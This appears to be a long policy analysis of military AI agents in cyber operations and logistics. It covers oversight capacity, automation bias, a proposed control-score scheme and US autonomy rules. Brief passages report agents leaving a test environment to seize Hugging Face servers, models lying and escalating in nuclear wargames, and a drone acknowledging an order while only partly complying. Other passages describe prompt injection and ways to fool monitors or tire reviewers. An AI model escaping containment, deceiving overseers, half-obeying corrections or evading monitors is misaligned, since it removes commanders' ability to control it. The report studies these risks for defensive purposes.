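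3. Without good rules, advances in hacking reach adversaries as easily as defenders.
4. Adversaries' use of agents pushes defenders to deploy their own before anyone has fixed the technical faults.

If this is right, solving one problem alone will not help much. Better explanations of an agent's choices, for example, would not give a commander the authority to use it. The analysis is based on a literature review, advice from unnamed experts and three months of weekly discussions among the researchers. They did not measure how strongly each problem affects the next.

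The second link looks the weakest. Army Cyber Command set up its agent task force in April 2026 and had agents working on its own network by October, with no public sign that it had solved the problem of trust. Pugh told the same October conference that the Army "can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears", MeriTalk reports. Fear of falling behind currently seems a stronger influence than distrust, so agents may be in use before there are rules for them.

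There is better evidence that hacking ability spreads. In July, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027. Dotterrer and colleagues mostly use "escalation" to mean this spread, rather than a crisis in which two states respond to each other with growing force.

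Their claim about technical limits is outdated. They write that the most consequential weakness of attacking agents is an "inability to sustain coherent, multi-stage operations", and cite a benchmark on which GPT-5.2 Codex never succeeded. Mythos Preview's complete takeovers in April show that not all agents have this weakness. They also write that agents need several attempts to succeed once, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The paper also says elsewhere that advanced models are increasingly effective at attacking several computers in sequence without special software.

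In July, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and took control of servers at Hugging Face. This weakens the argument that simulations prove little because some agents that did well in them found nothing when tested on live company networks. Hugging Face detected the agents, though, and no public test has shown an agent working for weeks against an alert military opponent. Such an operation would also require judgements that, according to Dotterrer and colleagues, no benchmark measures, including whether an attack is worth the risk of revealing who carried it out.

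### Defence: wrong responses

Autonomous network-defence agents have mostly learned through reinforcement learning in simulators. A simulator usually gives the agent the complete state of the network, but on a real network some sensors fail, reports arrive late and harmless activity looks suspicious. An agent that has never had to act on partial information may respond confidently to information that is an hour old.

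The design of these agents makes the problem worse because each takes a fixed number of inputs and chooses from a fixed set of actions. If a headquarters adds 20 computers or joins its network to an ally's, engineers may have to retrain the agent. Agents trained in simulators also often have to learn to detect intrusions from scratch, although real networks already have tools for that. Dotterrer and colleagues want the agents to learn to combine those tools, as a human analyst does.

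Language-model agents can read a description of a new network, so they avoid some of this retraining. It is less clear whether they defend the network well. Simbian, which sells AI for security work, tested leading models on records from real systems. SecurityBrief reports that the models fell well short of working as stand-alone defenders. Simbian has an interest in showing that a model needs additional software such as its own.

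A wrong response to a cyberattack can do as much harm as an intrusion. Developments Today's *The Army is testing how far autonomous cyber defense should go* points out that a defending agent that acts too broadly could disrupt friendly operations or block legitimate traffic in a crisis. Ordinary security software has already caused this kind of disruption. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

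Even if an agent is accurate, most of the systems it cuts off may be friendly, because attacks are rare compared with normal activity. In a hypothetical network, 10 of the 10,000 daily connections are hostile, and the agent catches nine of them and cuts them off. The table shows how the result changes with the rate at which the agent mistakes legitimate connections for hostile ones.

| Legitimate connections wrongly flagged | Hostile connections cut | Legitimate connections cut | Share of cuts that are wrong |
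|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | About 100 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 9 | About 10 | 53% |
| 0.01% | 9 | About 1 | 10% |

Pugh says that Panoptic Junction, the Army's AI monitoring platform, detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90%. If he means that it catches nine attacks in ten, the platform could belong in any row of the table. A commander would also need to know its false alarm rate before letting an agent act on its alerts.

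An enemy can also deliberately provoke a wrong response. If an intruder makes an artillery unit's computer send suspicious traffic, the agent may isolate that computer just when the unit needs it. The intruder then disrupts the unit without attacking its software.

Prompt injection is another danger, because a defending agent has to read material that attackers have written. Dotterrer and colleagues recommend Meta's "Rule of Two", under which no agent should have private data, exposure to untrusted content and the power to take consequential actions all at the same time. An agent that reads a headquarters' logs, examines suspicious emails and disconnects computers has all three. One solution is to split the work, much as CaMeL does, so that the agent that reads the emails can report only to a separate program with a short list of permitted responses.

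Which actions an agent may take without approval should depend on what each computer does. Wrongly isolating a clerk's laptop for ten minutes does little harm. For an air defence radar, the agent might be allowed to block one outside address but need approval to disconnect the radar itself. The officer on duty would then have to decide quickly, but only about a few systems.

### Offence: the wrong network

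Cyberattacks can spread far beyond their targets. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, and the White House later put the damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya spread by rules its developers had written, but an AI agent chooses its next step based on what it finds, so its commander may be unable to predict even how it will spread.

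An agent can gain access to systems that its commander has no authority to enter. A commander may have permission to enter one enemy server, for example, but that server may hold a working password for another that a cloud company runs in a neutral country. The agent could log in to the second server as the next step in its task. In 2016, when US Cyber Command prepared to delete Islamic State propaganda online, American agencies argued over whether to warn allied governments whose countries hosted some of the servers. An agent needs a rule that makes it stop when it reaches a server in an allied or neutral country.

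A policy enforcement point could compare every address with a list of approved targets. This works for a fixed military network but less well in the cloud, where many customers may share one address and a target's address may belong to somebody else the next day. The list would need an expiry time, and someone would have to confirm again who owns an address before an attack.

Units can also interfere with one another. In 2008, the US military shut down an online forum that the CIA and Saudi Arabia had set up to watch extremists. Commanders believed extremists were using it to plan attacks on troops in Iraq. The operation ended a source of intelligence and accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas, according to the Washington Post.

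The officials in that case at least knew about the forum and had argued over it. An agent might disable a network without having been told that another unit is watching it. Giving the agent a list of networks to avoid would help, but the list would reveal the other units' operations to anyone who captured the agent. It would be safer to keep the list outside the agent, in software that blocks forbidden targets without giving a reason. Repeated blocks would still reveal some of the list, so the number of targets an agent may propose also needs a limit.

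An agent may also blame the wrong attacker. British and American agencies reported in 2019 that a Russian group called Turla had taken over an Iranian group's tools and servers and used them for its own spying. An agent that traced those intrusions to the Iranian servers and struck back would have hit the wrong country. An agent often has only technical clues like these, whereas intelligence officers can compare them with intercepted messages or human sources.

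The target of a cyber operation can misjudge its purpose. An agent whose commander wanted only a list of email addresses might follow a chain of passwords into an enemy's missile warning system. The enemy could not easily tell whether the agent was there to spy or to disable the system before a strike.

### Escalation in simulated crises

Researchers have studied whether language models make such crises worse. In 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI tested seven models on 400 short scenarios written by experts, some of them about military escalation. In each scenario, the model recommended an action for a named country. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Models also often recommended milder action for China and Russia than for the United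 States and Britain.

These were single recommendations, so they could not show how two agents would react to each other. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested this in early 2026 by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then chose an action from a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used nuclear weapons, usually in a limited strike. No model chose to give way, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

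The models also lied about their intentions, and when threatened, they escalated more often than they backed down. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply under a deadline. This is the most relevant finding for cyber operations, where the main argument for using agents is the pressure to act in time.

The 95% figure is not a reliable forecast. Twenty-one games among three models are a small sample, and the scenarios began in a serious crisis. The ladder offered nuclear options at every turn, and the simulation sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen, to imitate accidents. No humans played under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been. A model may also behave differently when it is obviously playing a game, and real leaders have advisers, allies and voters to consider.

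Neither experiment gave a model control of a computer network. A defending agent that can only isolate its own side's computers has no means of escalating a conflict. The results are more relevant to agents that recommend or launch counterattacks, and are a reason to test those agents against each other, with and without deadlines, before deployment.

### What military commands let agents do

Army Cyber Command has described its use of agents in the most detail. Its Task Force Lexington built agents for a few roles, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst, and trained them in a sandbox before allowing them onto the Army's part of the DoD network. By August they were hunting for intruders and helping manage security risks, according to TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*. Cyber Protection Teams defend networks, and the command has since mapped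 out a whole team made up of agents.

Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads US Army Cyber Command, said in August that no agent had been turned loose "to assume risk", and in October that all work had a human in the loop. A governance board decides which tasks an agent may later do unsupervised, according to Ceder's *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (2026). Eubank wants to reduce the guardrails step by step as the agents prove themselves.

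His description leaves some doubt about what "in the loop" means. He also said each team of agents checks in with its human team daily. If people only review a day's work afterwards, an agent may already have acted on a mistake for hours.

An agent's speed makes it difficult to check all of its work. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months. Even if checking the work took that officer only a tenth as long as doing it, it would take about 12 working days. The command would have to employ several checkers for each agent, check only samples or give up most of the agent's speed.

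The Army is now moving from detection to response. Its Project Griffin is meant to produce agents that act on threats without waiting for a person. The project drew 108 submissions, and in October the Army was about to award contracts to two companies. Pugh also plans agents that lure attackers away from important systems and others that test the Army's defences. The Army has not decided which responses Griffin's agents may carry out. Eubank said the question was whether "we as humans" are ready to let an agent take action.

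One idea is to loosen human control of agents as the danger increases. In April, the Army brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon for an exercise on AI agents in cyber defence, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the scenario was a crisis in the Indo-Pacific with continuous cyberattacks. Developments Today describes a "risk continuum", on which people control agents tightly in routine conditions and more loosely in a major war. Looser control makes sense if delay is the greater danger, but wrongly disconnecting a system also does more damage in wartime. Commanders would need to test the looser settings in peacetime so that they know how agents behave under them before a major attack.

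Officials say much less about offence. Eubank lists attacking networks among the missions for which his command uses AI, but does not explain what the agents do in an attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports on documents that show the military trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack adversaries. The documents are compatible with Eubank's assurance that a person is in the loop today, because they concern an ambition and he was describing current work. But neither he nor US Cyber Command has said publicly which steps of an attack an agent may take without approval.

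## Can commanders notice a loss of control and reverse it?

Commanders can notice some losses of control in time, mainly when the problem affects something they can count, such as stock, spending or missed reports. They are less likely to notice that an agent has misunderstood its orders or left something out, especially if one person supervises many agents. Sahoo designed his control score to help with this, but his worked example contains errors.

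### Six seconds per decision

Suppose one officer supervises 50 agents, and each agent refers 12 decisions an hour to the officer. That is 600 an hour, or one every six seconds, which is too little time to read an order form, let alone check it against the depot's stock. If a proper check takes a minute, the work needs ten people working without breaks, or 30 to cover a full day in eight-hour shifts.

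Field experiments with drone swarms have also needed a team of people. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, a 2023 account of trials for DARPA's OFFSET programme, describes five human roles. The commander followed the overall situation without directing the swarm, an operator turned the plan into tactics, and an engineer monitored the radio network and the condition of individual vehicles. Others handled field operations and support.

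Armed forces adopt AI partly so that they need fewer people. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) recall that a US Army corps using the Maven system needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. A force that hired enough reviewers to check every output would lose some of that saving.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, imagines a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. One analyst working eight hours would have less than ten minutes for each of the 50. His main worry is the scale of destruction rather than careless approval. Armed forces have often left lawful targets alone, sometimes because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. Without that limit, destruction could grow far beyond past levels even if every approval were lawful. His argument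 is theoretical and offers no data, but someone reviewing one target at a time would miss the change it describes.

### Do people trust machine advice too much?

Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's advice, can lead people to act on wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alert. In 2003, faulty identification by Patriot air defence systems and crews' habit of relying on the automatic settings contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that deserves trust. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

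In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The figure peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, then fell to 16% for those with the most. These rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on advice, not how often that reliance did harm.

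The participants in the earlier survey were members of the public. In May 2025, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from that survey. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the public. Because about half the advice was right, the rates roughly double when only trials with wrong advice are counted, to 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public after adjusting for differences between the groups.

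West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment cannot prove it. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the source had been extensively tested (8.5%) as when told that it was still being tested (4.6%). How an officer describes an agent's test record could therefore affect how closely staff check its work.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials. That figure looks too high, because the analysis seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. With 236 cadets, five easy trials each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 easy trials with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516.

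An experiment with serving personnel offers some evidence against automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, says participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, particularly when the expected collateral damage was high. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The experiment does not show whether participants would have caught a wrong recommendation, and Shereshevsky warns against reading too much into one study.

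Sources disagree about what happened in actual operations. CIGI's *AI at War* cites a report that Israeli personnel often approved targets from the Lavender system in under 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds are probably wrong, and say that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept.

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, found no significant effect either way when software labelled people and objects in simulated decisions about whether to shoot. But the situations were simple, and participants could see them for themselves. An officer supervising a supply agent may know only what the agent reports about the depot.

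Security analysts more closely resemble the people who would supervise a cyber agent. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a ten-month study of 45 analysts and their 3,090 queries to language models. The analysts mostly asked for help with interpreting data and with writing, and made the decisions themselves. But over-reliance was a central concern among the 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026).

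This evidence suggests that trained people do not automatically approve whatever a machine recommends, at least when they consider one important decision at a time. It is much weaker evidence of how they would handle the three-hundredth parts order of a shift. Kahn and colleagues also could not test whether cadets missed problems that the software failed to raise. Agents that sort information before a commander sees it, such as Agent Network's, create that risk, as a commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) also argues.

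Reliable agents may be harder to supervise, because an officer who has seen 500 correct orders has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

### Fewer approvals and better checks

One remedy is to ask people to review fewer decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired, and finds that asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. The paper did not test this on people, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen.

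Suppose an officer reviews 600 decisions an hour, six of which are harmful. With six seconds for each decision, the officer might catch one in five of the harmful ones, or 1.2 an hour on average. If software refers only the 30 decisions that look riskiest, the officer has two minutes for each and might catch nine in ten of the harmful ones among them. If four of the six harmful decisions are among the 30, the officer catches an average of 3.6. But if the software is bad at recognising risk and refers only one of the six, the average falls to 0.9, which is lower than when the officer reviewed all 600.

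Companies that build agents have also noticed approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity described it as a core weakness, and Microsoft told the US government that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a person.

Random sampling can cover the decisions that nobody reviews individually. A 5% sample of the 600 decisions is 30 an hour, which again allows two minutes to review each. If one agent makes ten bad decisions during a shift, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 40%. For a single disastrous decision, the chance is 5%. Sampling can therefore help find an agent that repeatedly makes bad decisions, but it is a poor way to stop a single irreversible act.

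The reviewers also need checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them, along with breaks, rotations and audits. These measures work even when reviewers are too tired to notice their own fatigue. In a live operation, the system would have to block every planted error from taking effect, including any that a reviewer approved.

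Asking people to make their own judgement before they see the machine's also reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). This takes longer, so it suits the 30 decisions better than the 600. Explanations are less dependable because they can increase over-reliance. They seem to help mainly when checking the answer is much easier than working it out, so a map reference that an officer can look up is probably more useful than a paragraph of the agent's reasoning.

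Software can also monitor the agents and, unlike a person, can check all 600 decisions. A second language model may make the same mistakes as the agent, as with the "box of 12", but simple rules would help catch them. *Trusting the Tool* tests the related worry that an AI system auditing code for security flaws relies too much on its own tools' assurances.

### Sahoo's six metrics

Sahoo's proposed control score has one metric for each of the six failures described earlier. Each metric runs from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control).

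| Metric | How it is calculated | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive alignment | 1 minus the average distance between what operators meant by a set of instructions and what the agent understood | 0.7 |
| Correction impact | Actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change, then divided by a target and capped at 1 | 0.6 |
| Epistemic alignment | 1 minus (largest gap between the agent's and operator's confidence in any key assessment ÷ maximum gap) | 0.6 |
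| Irreversibility remaining | 1 minus (irreversibility used ÷ budget) | 0.3 |
| Synchronisation freshness | 1 minus (time since the last confirmed checkpoint ÷ maximum time) | 0.5 |
| Swarm coherence | Share of agents that answered the latest probe correctly and are following their confirmed orders | 0.7 |

For example, if an agent is 90% sure that a lorry carries weapons and the operator is 30% sure, the gap between their beliefs is 0.6. With a maximum gap of 1, epistemic alignment is 0.4. A checkpoint is a briefing in which the agent summarises its beliefs, plans and commitments for the operator to confirm. A probe is a small, harmless correction, such as turning a spare sensor slightly, that the agent should not be able to distinguish from an ordinary command.

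Sahoo applies the irreversibility budget, the cap on hard-to-undo effects, by scoring every tool call from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (impossible to undo). Reading a database scores 0, and transmitting permission to release a weapon scores 1. The commander sets the budget, and the agent has to show how much of it the planned actions would use.

A fixed score for each action can fail to reflect the actions' combined effect. In the river-crossing example, booking the ferry, releasing the drivers and moving the fuel might score 0.1 each. Together they use 0.3 of a budget of 5, even though the brigade can no longer cross anywhere else.

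The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six metrics, and it determines how much the agent may do.

| Score | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | The mission continues with routine monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | More checkpoints and probes |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | Reversible actions only; the budget is frozen |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | The agent protects itself and holds position; a person must authorise each action |
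| Below 0.2 | Safe state | The agent carries out a predefined behaviour, such as returning to base |

If an agent persists in a mistaken belief, the commander can order a belief reset. A partial reset returns the disputed assessments to a neutral starting point, and the agent rebuilds them from sources the operator has approved. A full reset does this for the agent's entire assessment of the situation. Both depend on a record of which source supports which belief, so that an audit can trace the bad information and other agents can be warned.

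### Eight drones at a river crossing

In Sahoo's hypothetical mission, eight drones watch a contested river crossing. Each drone has an irreversibility budget of 5, the group has a collective budget of 25, and checkpoints occur every 15 minutes.

At minute 23, an enemy feeds in false sensor data about a valuable target, and three of the eight drones accept it as real. At minute 28, the commander orders all eight to disregard the target. Two of the three comply. The third acknowledges the order but shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from the target. A partial belief reset at minute 33 makes it comply, and by minute 45 the mission has returned to normal.

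| | Minute 0 | Minute 23 | Minute 28 | Minute 33 | Minute 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive alignment | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 | Not given |
| Correction impact | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 | Not given |
| Epistemic alignment | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.82 | Not given |
| Irreversibility remaining | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Not given |
| Synchronisation freshness | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Not given |
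| Swarm coherence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Not given |
| **Score** | **0.92** | **0.64** | **0.58** | **0.71** | **0.86** |
| **Level** | Normal | Elevated | Restricted | Elevated | Normal |

The correction figures do not use a consistent scale. At minute 28, the drone makes 40% of the intended change and scores 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. At minutes 0 and 33, changes of 92% and 88% score 0.92 and 0.88, which implies a target of 1. Sahoo never states the target but may have meant it to vary with the size of the correction, since his certification tests require 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones. With a target of 1 throughout, the score at minute 28 would be 0.40, which is still "restricted" but at the boundary with "minimal".

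The lower target also hides the disobedience. Correction impact was 0.67 at minute 28, above its alert threshold of 0.6, although Sahoo writes that it fell below. The restrictions came from the belief metric, which was at 0.58. If that had stayed at 0.64, the drone could have ignored most of a direct order without triggering a correction impact alert or any limit on its actions. The score also doesn't capture the combined effect of two weakening metrics, although Sahoo claims it does, because it equals only the lowest metric.

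The recovery to a score of 0.86 at minute 45 has a different problem. That score requires every metric to be at least 0.86, but irreversibility remaining was 0.71 at minute 33, and used budget is not restored automatically. A drone with a budget of 5 would have used 1.45, so the commander would have to raise its budget to about 10.4 to reach 0.86. Sahoo lets commanders add to a budget, but the scenario mentions no such decision. Without one, the score cannot rise above 0.71, and the mission stays at "elevated".

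An agent loses autonomy just by using its budget as planned. Once it has used more than 20%, its level can no longer be "normal". Past 40%, it may take only reversible actions, so most of the budget is unusable unless the commander steps in. The low-budget alert comes at 70%, long after both restrictions have begun. Keeping the budget as a separate limit and leaving it out of the score seems an easy fix.

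The swarm coherence value has a smaller error. One drone in eight was not following its orders at minute 28, so the value should have been 0.875 by Sahoo's definition. Correcting it would not have changed the overall score.

### Can software measure intent and belief?

Errors in an example are easy to correct, but reliable inputs for the metrics will be harder to find. Sahoo accepts that the metrics still need calibration.

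Calculating interpretive alignment requires measuring how far apart two meanings are, and Sahoo has no settled method for doing this. Because the score is an average, it can also hide rare but serious misunderstandings. An agent that understands 95 of 100 test instructions perfectly and gets five completely wrong scores 0.95, the same as the drones at the start of their mission. The metric comes from tests in which officers have written down what each instruction means. In the scenario, the score changes from minute to minute, but Sahoo does not explain how anyone would measure it in flight.

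Correction impact depends on which behaviour someone measures. The transport agent that sent its trucks south but left its fuel in the north would score 1 on trucks and 0 on fuel.

An agent's beliefs are even harder to check and correct. A language model can state a confidence, but that number may have little to do with why it chose an action. A belief reset could delete false reports from its memory but leave the plans it based on them. The metric also compares the agent's beliefs with the operator's, not with the facts. If the operator had believed the false sensor data too, epistemic alignment might have stayed at 0.95, and the score at minute 23 would have been 0.85. The mission would have continued as normal, even though the target did not exist.

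Other parts of the scheme rely on things that software can count, such as time since the last checkpoint, budget used and replies to probes, and these look practical now. But a confirmed checkpoint proves only that somebody confirmed it. With 50 agents and a checkpoint every 15 minutes, one officer would have 200 to confirm each hour, or one every 18 seconds. The scheme adds checkpoints when scores fall, which is also when the officer has more to deal with. Sahoo lists this workload as a limitation and suggests that AI might handle routine monitoring, but this again raises the question of who would check that AI.

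### Attacking the monitor

An enemy could trigger the restrictions on purpose, which Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance". The score is the lowest of six metrics, so the enemy needs to lower only one. False sensor data could make an agent and its operator disagree. Jamming could make an agent miss a checkpoint, after which it is limited to reversible actions. An enemy might also make a good source look compromised, so that a belief reset discards accurate information. Or it might make a healthy drone appear to misbehave, so that the others cut it off.

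In the drone scenario, false data misled three drones, and the response restricted all eight for about five minutes. Sahoo counts some repositioning as irreversible, so the five drones that were not misled may have been unable to move to follow a real crossing.

He suggests keeping the thresholds secret, varying them at random within approved limits and including such attacks in tests. Testing is clearly worthwhile. Random thresholds would make it harder for an enemy to stay just above or below a limit, but would do little against an attack that drives a metric close to zero. They would also make the agents less predictable for their own commander. It might be better to restrict the suspect drone at once but require a second, independent sign of trouble before restricting the whole group, although this would slow the response to a real problem that affects every drone.

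Enemies can also target the people who review an AI agent's actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down with approval requests or to hide a harmful action behind an innocent summary. An enemy who can trigger 200 harmless alerts may tire reviewers enough that they approve a harmful order.

### When stopping is dangerous

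A safe state is a predefined, harmless behaviour that a system falls back to when control is in doubt. Sahoo's examples are returning to base, holding position and powering down. None of these is safe in every situation. A drone that holds position under fire may be lost, and an agent that stops halfway through a job may leave things worse than if it had never started. The fallback has to suit the task and how far the agent has got with it, as these invented examples show.

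| What the agent is doing | Danger of simply stopping | Possible safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Moving 30 computers to a new login server, with 12 done | The two groups cannot work together | Finish the move, or put all 30 back |
| Supplying a unit that has half a day's fuel | The unit's vehicles stop | Continue the last approved deliveries; start nothing new |
| Keeping an intruder out of a network | The intruder returns | Keep existing blocks; add none without approval |
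| Flying a drone over a battle | The drone runs out of power or is shot down | Fly home by a route chosen in advance |

Somebody has to test these fallbacks, including from difficult starting conditions. Conventional software, rather than the agent, should carry them out where possible, because a commander who no longer trusts the agent has little reason to trust it to shut itself down.

### What aviation does differently

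Aviation has a tested method for cases like this, called run-time assurance. It pairs a complicated controller, which engineers cannot fully verify, with a simple backup, and a monitor switches to the backup when it detects danger. *Certified Control* (2021) describes one such arrangement in the Boeing 777, which runs a complex flight controller alongside one based on the older 747 that keeps the aircraft within limits engineers already understand.

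The best evidence comes from Auto GCAS, a system that stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. If a crash is imminent, it takes over and performs a set manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, it has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Air Combat Command and Defence Blog explain that it is designed to act only when necessary to prevent a collision and that the pilot can override it.

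Auto GCAS has a much easier task than a monitor for AI agents. It can measure height and speed, it has a clear definition of a crash, and the same manoeuvre usually prevents one. It does not need to know what the pilot believes or intends. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to AI controllers. In its case study with groups of F-16s, run-time checks prevented collisions even when neural networks gave unsafe commands, but the danger was still physical and easy to define.

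The method could work for the parts of an agent's job that have similarly clear limits. A monitor can check that a depot keeps at least 40 alternators, or that a headquarters keeps one working radio link, regardless of why an agent would do something else. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) goes further by checking whether a command would leave a vehicle able to finish its mission within its remaining budget.

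The same idea might work better than adding up irreversibility scores. Before the agent moves the fuel to the river bank, a monitor could check whether the brigade could still cross elsewhere within, say, six hours. If it couldn't, the move would need approval, however small it looked by itself. Planners would have to keep the travel times and ferry bookings up to date, and the check still wouldn't detect that the agent had chosen the wrong river.

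## Who sets the limits, and who answers for the agent's acts?

In the United States, the DoD sets most of an agent's limits through its own policies and contracts, and its commanders answer for most of the results. But the DoD's main rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers only weapons, so it does not apply to an agent that orders parts or defends a network. Suppliers set limits too, by training their models to refuse certain work. Anthropic and the DoD have spent much of 2026 in court over what the DoD may do to a supplier that insists on such limits.

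### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version of the directive, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version also did neither, although many people believed otherwise.

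The directive requires an autonomous weapon to end an engagement or get more input from the operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If a commander sends a loitering munition to search five square kilometres for an hour and it finds no target, it may not extend the search on its own. The directive specifies what happens when a limit runs out, unlike the orders for the fictional rescue vehicle described earlier.

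Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before they enter service. If later changes to the software, mission or surroundings take a weapon outside what the officials approved, it needs a new review. Some weapons are exempt from senior review, such as operator-supervised guns that shoot down missiles aimed at a crewed ship.

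### What the directive leaves out

The directive has a list of exclusions, and most supply and cyber agents are on it.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that chooses its own targets | Yes | It is an autonomous weapon |
| Agent that attacks or defends a computer network | No | The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities |
| Supply boat that steers itself | No, if unarmed | The directive excludes unarmed platforms |
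| Spare-parts agent | No | It is not a weapon system |
| Agent that suggests targets | Probably not | It is not clearly a weapon system, though the weapon that strikes may be subject to the directive |

The last row matters for Agent Network because a commander who picks a target from the agents' list still exercises judgement over the use of force, but the directive does not clearly require anyone to test how the agents compiled that list.

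The exclusion of cyber operations is harder to justify on grounds of harm. An agent that shuts down a power station could hurt more people than many weapons, yet it needs none of the six approvals. Separate rules govern who may authorise a cyberattack, but they are largely classified, so outsiders cannot compare them with the directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) also points out that the directive binds only the DoD. It does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

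President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June (White House, 2026) gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk, and asked how the DoD would reduce that risk if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the DoD does not appear to have published a new version. It may have missed the deadline or issued the new version without making it public.

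### Other American rules

The DoD's January strategy required "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services within 180 days (by 8 July). Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) interprets this to mean that AI use has to meet only the legal standard for force in general, with no stricter standard for autonomy. The strategy did not explicitly drop the older preference for human control, so two commanders could reasonably disagree about which standard applies.

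The same strategy lets a monthly Barrier Removal Board waive any requirement that is not in statute, as Courtney explains in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026). Directives and instructions are not statutes, so in principle the board could waive parts of them. The strategy also calls for new models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, although the armed services routinely take three to six months to authorise software for their networks. Faster approval would leave less time to find out how a new model behaves, and the vending-machine tests showed that an upgrade can make a supply agent perform worse.

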